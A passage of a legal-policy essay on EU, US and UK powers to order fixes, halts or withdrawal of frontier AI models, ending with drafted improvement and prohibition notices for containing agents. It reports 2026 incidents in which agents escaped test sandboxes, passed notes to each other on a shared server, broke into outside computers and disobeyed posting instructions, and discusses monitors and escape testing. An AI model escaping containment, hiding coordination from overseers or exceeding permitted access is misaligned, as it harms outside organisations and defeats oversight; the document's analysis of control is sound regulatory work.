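If a provider's answers to its questions aren't good enough, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act also lets it evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if the provider's paperwork is complete. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

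*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the European Commission demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that it can't see what the testers are trying. Neither the Garante nor California's attorney general has an equivalent power designed for AI models.

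### Fixing a model and withdrawing it

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request three kinds of measure from providers "where necessary and appropriate". It can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (paragraph 1(a)). It can request measures to mitigate a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" (paragraph 1(b)). It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (paragraph 1(c)).

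Paragraph 1(a) does not cover Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. If a provider neglects those duties, the Commission can fine it, but must normally evaluate the model before requesting mitigation. Paragraph 1(c) has no such condition and, read literally, allows the Commission to request a model's withdrawal without evaluating it first. However, EU law also requires official measures to be proportionate. A provider could therefore challenge a withdrawal by showing that a new safeguard would have been enough, and the Commission would want an evaluation to prove otherwise.

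The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems rather than models. Withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply, and recalling it means getting it back from customers or disabling it. For a model on the developer's own servers, either measure would probably mean cutting off European customers. A recall would do little about a model that people have already downloaded, as the Italian data protection authority's order against DeepSeek showed.

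Before requesting information, access or measures, the AI Office may try to persuade the provider through a structured dialogue, but it doesn't have to. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk during a dialogue about measures, the Commission can make the provider's commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The provider then knows what it has to do and that the case is over. Anthropic did not have that certainty when Lutnick lifted his controls in June.

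The Commission can reopen a case if a provider breaks its commitments. However, Article 101, which governs fines, doesn't list breaking a commitment as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to prove the original breach. Under EU competition law, it can fine a company for breaking a binding commitment alone.

### Is a "request" binding?

Articles 91 and 92 expressly oblige the provider to supply information and access, but Article 93 contains no sentence obliging it to carry out a requested measure. A provider might therefore conclude that it can decline the request.

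According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently "failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, which reproduces part of the Act's introductory text, treats such a failure as the infringement of an obligation. A request under Article 93 is therefore binding, though the Commission enforces it only through fines.

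The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A developer with €50 billion in turnover could face a fine of €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for one violation of California's SB 53. But if the developer earned €10 billion a year from the model in Europe, it would earn back the fine in less than two months. The Commission could presumably fine it again if it still refused to comply. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which would mount up over time, but it only empowers the Commission to impose fines. In Britain, defying a notice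 can lead to prison.

The table places each step on the enforcement pyramid.

| Step | What the Commission needs first | Place on the pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Nothing | Base |
| Request for information | A question about compliance, or a request from the scientific panel | Just above the base |
| Evaluation | Inadequate information, or a systemic risk to investigate | None; it is an inspection |
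| Request to comply or mitigate | A breach of Article 53 or 54, or a serious concern after an evaluation | Lower middle |
| Binding commitments | An offer from the provider | Lower middle |
| Fine | Preliminary findings and a chance to reply | Middle |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall | A judgment that it is necessary and appropriate | Near the top |

The top of this pyramid is weaker than in Ayres and Braithwaite's version, where a firm that ignores a fine can expect to be closed down. If a firm refuses to withdraw its model, the Commission's remedy under the AI Act is a fine. This is enough for a company that wants to keep its European customers, but it gives the Commission little leverage over one that has no assets or paying customers in the EU.

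### Urgent orders

The procedural regulation also lets the Commission act faster, by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It must also find, on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the Act, a finding that a British prohibition notice does not require.

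This second condition could matter if a provider had done every test properly and somebody then discovered a new danger. The Commission would have to argue that leaving the danger in place breaks the duty to mitigate systemic risk. It could also use Article 93(1)(c), which doesn't mention a breach.

The interim power is open to challenge because the Commission wrote it into its own regulation. The AI Act lets the Commission make detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, but does not mention interim orders. A provider could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that the legislature withheld. However, the Commission has a good precedent in *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), where the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order temporary measures in competition cases, although the regulation it was enforcing did not provide for them. The Commission could add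 that Article 93 already lets it seek a model's withdrawal, so the new rule mainly affects the timing.

### How these powers compare with British notices

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the rule on providers' procedural rights, which applies Article 18 of a 2019 regulation on product safety checks. Article 18 requires an authority to give the exact grounds for a measure and normally to allow the company at least ten working days to comment beforehand. In urgent cases, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. The Act applies these rules to model providers with any necessary changes, so they probably cover requests under Article 93.

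| | Improvement notice | Request to comply or mitigate | Prohibition notice | Request to restrict, withdraw or recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | At least 21 days to comply | Normally ten working days' hearing, then no fixed period | Can take effect at once | Same hearing, unless urgent |
| **Threshold** | A breach that continues or is likely to recur | A breach of Article 53 or 54, or a serious concern after an evaluation | Risk of serious personal injury | Necessary and appropriate |
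| **Specificity** | Legal provision, reasons and deadline | Exact grounds | What creates the risk | Exact grounds, but no stated conditions for return |
| **Effect of appeal** | Suspends the notice | No automatic suspension | No automatic suspension | No automatic suspension |

A provider has two months to challenge a Commission decision in the EU courts. The decision stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it, and to get a suspension the provider must normally show that it will otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Lost revenue rarely qualifies. A provider can probably also challenge a request under Article 93 before the Commission fines it for refusing, because EU courts review acts that change a company's legal position, whatever the Commission calls them.

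EU judges usually assess a decision on the facts and information available when the Commission made it. This is closer to the English approach in *Rotary Yorkshire* than to the UK Supreme Court's in *Chevron*. A developer whose model later turned out to be safe might therefore still lose a challenge to the decision.

The developer in the Californian example releases a model on 1 March 2027 without the outside test it had promised. If it also sold the model in Europe, the AI Office could ask for its test records on 8 March, with two weeks to reply. If the Office found the reply inadequate, it could get access to the model in early April and test it for six weeks. After the ten-day hearing, the Commission could request mitigation in early June. Most of these periods are guesses, and evaluations may well take longer, but the Californian judge would not have granted an injunction until October.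 If the danger looked urgent, the missing test would help the Commission to show a breach and order an interim measure within days.

### AI systems and national authorities

The Act regulates models separately from AI systems, which are products that use a model, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Under Article 79, a national authority that has good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to do so, the authority must ban or restrict the system in its country. Article 79 is closer to British practice than Article 93 is, because the authority normally sets a deadline to fix the fault before it prohibits the system.

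Its main use is still some way off, because the EU has postponed the rules for most high-risk systems until December 2027. The AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises a system if the same company built both the system and its model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office would therefore supervise ChatGPT, while a national authority would supervise a hospital's diagnostic tool that another company built on an OpenAI model.

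### The first requests

The Commission has so far used only its milder powers. In late August 2026 it sent two sets of requests for information. One asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so 24 August is more likely.

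The AI Office called the document a "Simple request for information", which is confusing because, according to Mondaq, a company can ignore a simple request about an AI system without penalty. Article 91, which covers requests about models, has no voluntary version, so recipients had to answer.

Some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Responsive regulation should work this way, provided the dialogue produced the same information. The EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in an interview reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests. Several Chinese firms also received them.

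Euronews, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), linked the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

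Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside it. The Act does exclude research and testing before a model reaches the market. But Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that arise from a model's development, and the exclusion shouldn't protect a model already on sale when the incident happens. The Commission would find it harder still to order a halt, because it can't withdraw a model from the market if the developer never put it there. Article 93 therefore gives it little power over purely internal use.

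As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation, request for measures, binding commitment or fine under these rules. However, its spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned its strongest power on 11 September, saying that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### Staff and political freedom

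The threat of restricting a model works only if developers believe the Commission can assess the model and is willing to act, and critics doubt both. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that only 40 people in the office worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers took effect. Virkkunen answered that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was helping, and that companies would have to provide information and access from August. Regnier later said that ENISA had access to most of the most advanced models and was testing them, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself.

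Forty people may be enough to supervise the few companies that build frontier models, especially with help from the scientific panel. But ENISA's expertise is in cybersecurity, so it can't tell the Commission much about biological weapons. The Commission also hasn't yet published an evaluation that would show how good its testers are.

The political doubt is harder to answer. The leading developers are American, and the US government dislikes European regulation of its technology companies. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed EU rules for online platforms, from entering the United States. Regnier replies that the EU will not compromise on its safety standards and that companies must prove people can use their services safely. The second claim overstates the Act, which doesn't require a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

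The Commission has at least shown that it will penalise a large American company. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. But Google could pay and keep its search engine running. Withdrawing a frontier model would also cut off the European businesses that depend on it, so the Commission would face complaints from them as well as from Washington.

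## Proposed emergency powers in the United States and Britain

U.S. and British officials have no equivalent of the Commission's power to seek a model's withdrawal, but legislators in both countries proposed one in 2026. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a frontier model.

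### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

The Secretary could issue an order only against an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping somebody with a weapon in a way that isn't publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

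An imminent catastrophic risk is defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition can be met even when the disaster itself is far off. If a model has a material chance of helping somebody build a weapon within five years, that risk arguably exists today, and the Secretary could act early, as HSE did over silica dust. A developer would reply that "imminent" must mean more, because otherwise the word adds almost nothing. Congress could settle the point by stating how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

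The definition excludes information that people can already get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model" (foundation models are general-purpose AI models). Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that rival models could find the same weaknesses. That argument wouldn't meet this exclusion, though showing that the weaknesses were already public might. The exclusion avoids the problem with Anthropic's severity scale, under which five equally dangerous models would each score zero. But a developer could still argue that help from a rival's chatbot is "publicly available", so the wording needs clarifying.

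### From a provisional order to a final one

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The Secretary would normally have to notify the developer first and give it a chance to fix the fault and be heard. If the danger is too close to allow this, the Secretary could skip it, but would have to explain why in writing and promptly afterwards offer the developer a chance to fix the fault.

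Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March 2027. The developer must obey at once, and the bill sets the following limits.

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 March | Developer asks for an expedited hearing |
| 10 April | Secretary holds the hearing and decides |
| 15 April | Provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 14 July | Final order lapses, unless the Secretary renews it after a new finding |

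A developer that asks for a hearing on the first day must get a decision by 31 March, and the provisional order then lapses within a week unless the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary hasn't decided by 15 April, the order lapses anyway, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. Delay therefore ends the order, whereas Chevron's notice stayed in force throughout its long appeal.

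At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't say how much evidence is adequate. The Secretary makes the final decision, even if a hearing officer conducts the hearing. Except on constitutional grounds, the developer can't ask a court to review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. The developer could therefore spend 45 days under an order that no independent judge has considered.

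Once the Secretary issues a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, and the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. American courts applying this standard normally look only at the evidence the agency had when it made its decision, so a laboratory report that arrived later, like Chevron's, would probably not help the developer in court. But the developer could take the report to the Secretary, who has 14 days to answer a request to lift the order.

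Every order must describe what creates the risk, identify any corrective action that would remove it and state the conditions for lifting the order. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did none of these things. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the conditions or the risk has passed. Unlike a British business, the developer would have to wait for the Secretary to lift the order before restarting.

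An order can also apply only to certain users, uses or channels of access, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could let a company keep offering a chatbot as long as it ran a particular classifier. Unless the order says otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the model's answers. It probably wouldn't bind an outsider running a downloaded copy, because the bill binds outsiders only if they know about the order and act together with the developer.

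Breaching an order could cost $10 million a day. A person who breaches one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years, compared with two years under British law. If the Attorney General sues to enforce a final order, the developer can't reopen the question of its validity.

Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through Section 8. A developer could sue to block an attempt to do so by any other route. This looks like a response to the June export order, but Lutnick's stated reason for that order was that foreign military intelligence might use the models. Commerce could send another such letter and deny that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of its reasoning.

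### How a verifier can trigger an order

The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. If it decided that inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could decline to issue an order, and could also issue one without a referral.

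The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This gives a verifier a strong reason to put its doubts in writing, even though it might hesitate to report the client that hired it. Losing its licence is the main risk it faces, because the bill protects it from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

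The verifier's standard is weaker than Britain's "reasonably practicable" standard. The bill treats safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth $100 billion to the public and carries an expected catastrophic loss of $20 billion, and a $1 million safeguard would halve that loss. British law would require the safeguard because its cost is tiny compared with the risk it removes, but the American bill would not, because the model's expected benefits already outweigh its risk.

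The verifier must also assess the developer's internal use of a model, and an emergency order can stop that use even if the developer has never released the model. The European Commission has little power over unreleased models. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The Secretary could have considered an order under section 8, but would have needed evidence that the model might cause a far worse incident.

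Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, pushed to add language on containing models in August, after the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A containment rule would apply before a model escaped.

### What would happen to the state laws

In exchange for federal oversight, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. A state might argue that a law already in force isn't "new", but the summary would count against that argument.

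The states would lose less than it sounds, because state attorneys general who opted in could sue under the federal act for up to $1 million a day and for an injunction. If a developer released a model without a test it had promised in its framework, 30 days of violation could cost it $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for one violation of SB 53. States could no longer require more than Congress does. They might still be able to stop a model, because a stop order isn't clearly a disclosure, audit or reporting rule, although the bill does bar states from requiring approval before release.

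State lawmakers had already objected to a broader freeze on state AI laws in the bill's June draft. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the clause to set a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would survive.

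### The AI Kill Switch Act

Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Their bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their systems. This would be a useful addition to section 8, because an order to stop a system can work only if the developer is able to stop it.

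The table compares the two bills. Its details of the Kill Switch Act come from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* and TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Who gives the order** | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
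| **What allows an order** | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | An incident, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage |
| **Which models** | Trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over $100 million of training compute and at least $500 million in revenue the year before |
| **Unreleased models** | Covered | Not covered |
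| **Maximum civil penalty for defying an order** | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The Kill Switch Act mostly lets the government act after something has gone wrong. Its damage threshold is lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but the damage must already have happened. A loss of control qualifies even if nobody has died, so the government could act before anyone does if someone notices the loss of control in time.

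Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that attack. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only incidents outside structured testing and systems offered to third parties. The attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. Excluding tests makes sense while they stay contained, because developers need to find dangerous behaviour safely, but the exclusion should end when the model reaches somebody else's computers.

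TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company and supports the idea in principle, told Computer Weekly that a shutdown wouldn't undo an attack already under way. He added that criminals can run open or foreign models that an American order couldn't shut down, and that attackers might steal the switch or fake a shutdown order. A developer would need to verify every order before obeying it, without losing the time the switch was supposed to save.

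Congress would also have to reconcile the two bills if it passed both. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law authorises a halt for imminent catastrophic risk unless it expressly refers to section 8. Without such a reference in the other bill, a developer could challenge a Homeland Security shutdown as unauthorised while the danger continued.

### The British amendment

In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government turn off AI models and data centres in a dire emergency. Several other MPs supported it, as did the head of the campaign group ControlAI, who argued that Britain couldn't be sovereign over AI without this ability. Computer Weekly reported in July that the bill was still going through Parliament.

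An order against a data centre could stop a downloaded model even if its developer refused to cooperate. But the same building might serve hospitals and banks, so officials would need to know which machines were running the model. Many of the models that British people use run on servers abroad. Britain could order a foreign developer to cut off British users, but this would have the same weakness as Italy's block on ChatGPT.

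### Who wants a power to halt models

In June, Dario Amodei and Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block or reverse a release that fails safety standards. OpenAI's proposal also included an evaluator but gave it no power to block a model. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Such rules could require testing without letting anyone block a model that fails, so the call doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI has adopted Anthropic's position.

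Some of the demand comes from outside the industry. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt catastrophically risky models. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, supports a reliable off switch for every advanced model a company deploys.

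People who fear political misuse can point to the June order, which came while the Pentagon and Anthropic were in open dispute. Section 8 limits that danger by requiring reasons, conditions and a deadline, and by requiring that Congress receive a copy of each order within three days. But it gives the final decision to a political appointee, who must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones. A 45-day halt could badly damage a product launch even if the Secretary then let the order lapse.

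Early court review would reduce this danger. Congress could let a judge examine a provisional order within ten days while the model stays offline. The government would lose little, since it must soon defend its evidence at a hearing anyway. An official tempted to use an order to punish a company would also know that a judge would soon read the reasons for it.

Opponents also fear that regulation will make American companies less competitive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that replacing state AI laws with federal law would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in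 general, so it is weak evidence of what a rarely used emergency power would cost.

A halt could still be expensive. A provisional order followed by one final order could keep a model offline for up to 135 days, during which its customers might switch to a foreign rival that the Secretary can't control. TechRepublic adds that businesses relying on a halted model would need another one ready. These costs are a good reason to restrict only the dangerous use where possible, as section 8 allows, but a weak reason to deny the government any power to stop a model that might kill thousands of people.

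### Prospects in December 2026

Neither American bill has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Kill Switch Act is with the Homeland Security Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Lieu wants the House to pass the Kill Switch Act before this Congress ends on 3 January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then must start again in the next Congress.

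Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

A rival bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the government examine models before release. Reps. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to review a powerful model. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go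 ahead if the government missed its deadline. This is close to a permit, except that an overworked agency would let models through by default.

### Which proposals include an improvement notice?

Most of these proposals provide the severe powers at the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid but few of the milder ones below. *Congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, an online commentary, similarly objects that under the FRONTIER Act the government would learn about many incidents but could act only on large ones.

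The FRONTIER Act does include milder measures. A verifier can recommend corrective action, and the developer must describe its response within 14 days. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether that response is adequate, and the developer must report the outcome to the Under Secretary. Failing to reply or report can cost up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no penalty for refusing to make the recommended fix. An improvement notice, by contrast, would set a deadline for making the fix.

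The Secretary's notice before a provisional order comes closer to an improvement notice, because it lets the developer fix a fault under threat of a halt. But the Secretary can use it only for an imminent catastrophic risk. If a developer skipped a promised test and nobody could show that a catastrophe was imminent, the government would have to sue. The NSA's recommendations under Gottheimer's bill would also require repairs, but only before a release or a major change, so they wouldn't help with a fault discovered six months later.

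Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed federal inspectors who could order emergency shutdowns, as part of a plan to make AI companies obtain renewable federal charters. Like British inspectors, they could stop a system, but the published outline doesn't mention a power to order repairs.

Trahan's November revisions come closest to an improvement notice. They would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). An official could require the missing test by a set date and reserve the emergency order for models too dangerous to leave running. Trahan had not released the bill text by late November, so it is unclear whether the order would include a deadline, a penalty or a right of appeal.

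## What notices for a frontier model would have to say

The AI incidents of summer 2026 are known in enough detail to show what a notice against a frontier developer would need to contain. In each, AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks) got out of a safety test and into other organisations' computers.

### How agents escaped from their tests

OpenAI tests its models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model can reach. In spring 2026, agents in these sandboxes could contact a shared server that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents on that server on 12 May, and by 26 May an agent had used the server to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this, but the leaders who dealt with the server's failure in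 early July did not know agents were using it to exchange messages. OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted its tests. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face a few days later. The alert that led OpenAI to the cause came on 19 July, 68 days after the first note.

Many of the agents were stuck. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the server were among those 198.

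Anthropic's models could get out more easily, because an outside evaluator's sandbox was connected to the internet by mistake. The models had been told it was not. Anthropic accepts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the settings of the sandbox itself.

### A draft improvement notice

The two notices below assume a statute that does not yet exist. It would give developers a general duty to protect outsiders, so far as is reasonably practicable, from harm caused by the models they train, test or supply. It would also give inspectors powers modelled on sections 21 and 22 of Britain's 1974 Act. The 1974 Act is a poor fit because it protects outsiders only from risks to their health or safety. Agents that steal passwords from a software company don't usually threaten either, though uncontrolled agents in a hospital's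 network might.

Larkfield AI Ltd is an invented British developer, and L-4 is its newest model, which it has not released.

> **Improvement notice to Larkfield AI Ltd, 10 March 2027**
>
> You are breaking section 1 of the Act, which requires you to protect people outside your company from the models you test. On 3 March, L-4 agents in a hacking test used your package server to reach the internet, then used stolen passwords to enter two other companies' computers. Your logs record 212 outside connections over 31 hours, but nobody at Larkfield looked at them until one of the companies telephoned. You still have no monitor that can stop a test while it is running. By 21 April 2027 you must set up a system that (a) blocks outside connections by default, with at least two separate barriers, (b) checks agents' actions as they happen and alerts staff to a possible escape, and (c) stops the test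 if staff have not ruled out an escape within 30 minutes of an alert. You may instead take other equally effective measures. You will have complied when your system passes a test run inside a second sealed network. L-4, with its safeguards off and instructed to escape, must fail to do so for 72 hours. Your staff must also stage 300 escape attempts, and the monitor must detect every one.

HSE would probably split this into two notices, one for containment and one for monitoring.

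The measures come from what developers already do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes barriers designed so that one compromised service is not enough to let an agent out. The company's monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the work. Six weeks is a realistic deadline, because Anthropic put comparable measures in place in about a month.

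These precedents also help show what is reasonably practicable. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. If Larkfield spends £10 million a year running agents in tests, monitoring them would cost about £2 million more. Larkfield could argue that this cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, but the argument would be hard to win after the break-ins of 3 March, especially when two competitors already do much the same. A developer that runs only small, weak models would have a better case.

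The test has to measure the sandbox and the monitor rather than L-4's good behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about a model it was preparing to release, describes an experiment with very hard hacking tasks. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never tried. If L-4 doesn't try to escape, Larkfield can't learn whether the sandbox would contain it, so the notice requires L-4 to try.

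The test also has to be long enough. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model told to post its results only on the company's internal chat had published them on GitHub instead. The model took an hour to find the sandbox weakness that let it do this, so a half-hour test would have missed it. The test needs enough staged escape attempts too. A monitor that misses 1 per cent of escapes has about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 300 staged attempts. If the notice required only 50, a monitor that misses 6 per cent would have nearly the same chance of passing.

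An inspector might also suggest in a covering letter that Larkfield give agents a way to report that a task is impossible. OpenAI's figures on unsolved tasks make this a sensible precaution, but nobody has shown that it prevents escapes, so it is too uncertain to put in the notice.

### A draft prohibition notice

Larkfield has until late April to build its monitor, and L-4 could escape again before then. The inspector therefore serves another notice on the same day.

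> **Prohibition notice to Larkfield AI Ltd, 10 March 2027**
>
> Stop running L-4 with any tool that lets it execute code or use a network. This covers training, testing and internal use, and takes effect immediately. This activity involves a risk of serious harm to people outside your company. L-4 agents have already broken into two companies' computers. The server they escaped through is still connected to the internet, and you have no barrier behind it. You may restart once you have disconnected the server and L-4 has failed to escape in a 72-hour test inside a second sealed network. If L-4 finds a way out, close it and repeat the test. Until then, you may run L-4 with these tools only for this test.

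Without the last sentence, Larkfield could not carry out the test without breaching the notice.

The restart condition is based on a pause that OpenAI imposed on itself. On 20 September 2026, a model in training found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. As quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and "performed additional red-teaming", which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

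OpenAI's condition was more useful than anything in Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic, because it concerned a specific fault. But "additional red-teaming" could mean an afternoon or six months of work, and OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough. During the pause, its agents found other weaknesses that let them leave sandboxes and reach the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. Larkfield would also have to fix each weakness the test reveals, but it would know in advance what counts as passing.

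### What an order can stop separately

The inspector could leave Larkfield's public service alone because a developer can stop some uses of a model without stopping the rest.

| What stops | What can continue | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public access | Internal work, or use by approved customers | Approved organisations regained Mythos 5 while Fable 5 stayed offline |
| One capability | The rest of the service | OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first |
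| Tool use | Work that needs only text | OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters |
| Internal use | Work with other models | OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack |
| A training run | The public service and smaller runs | OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August |

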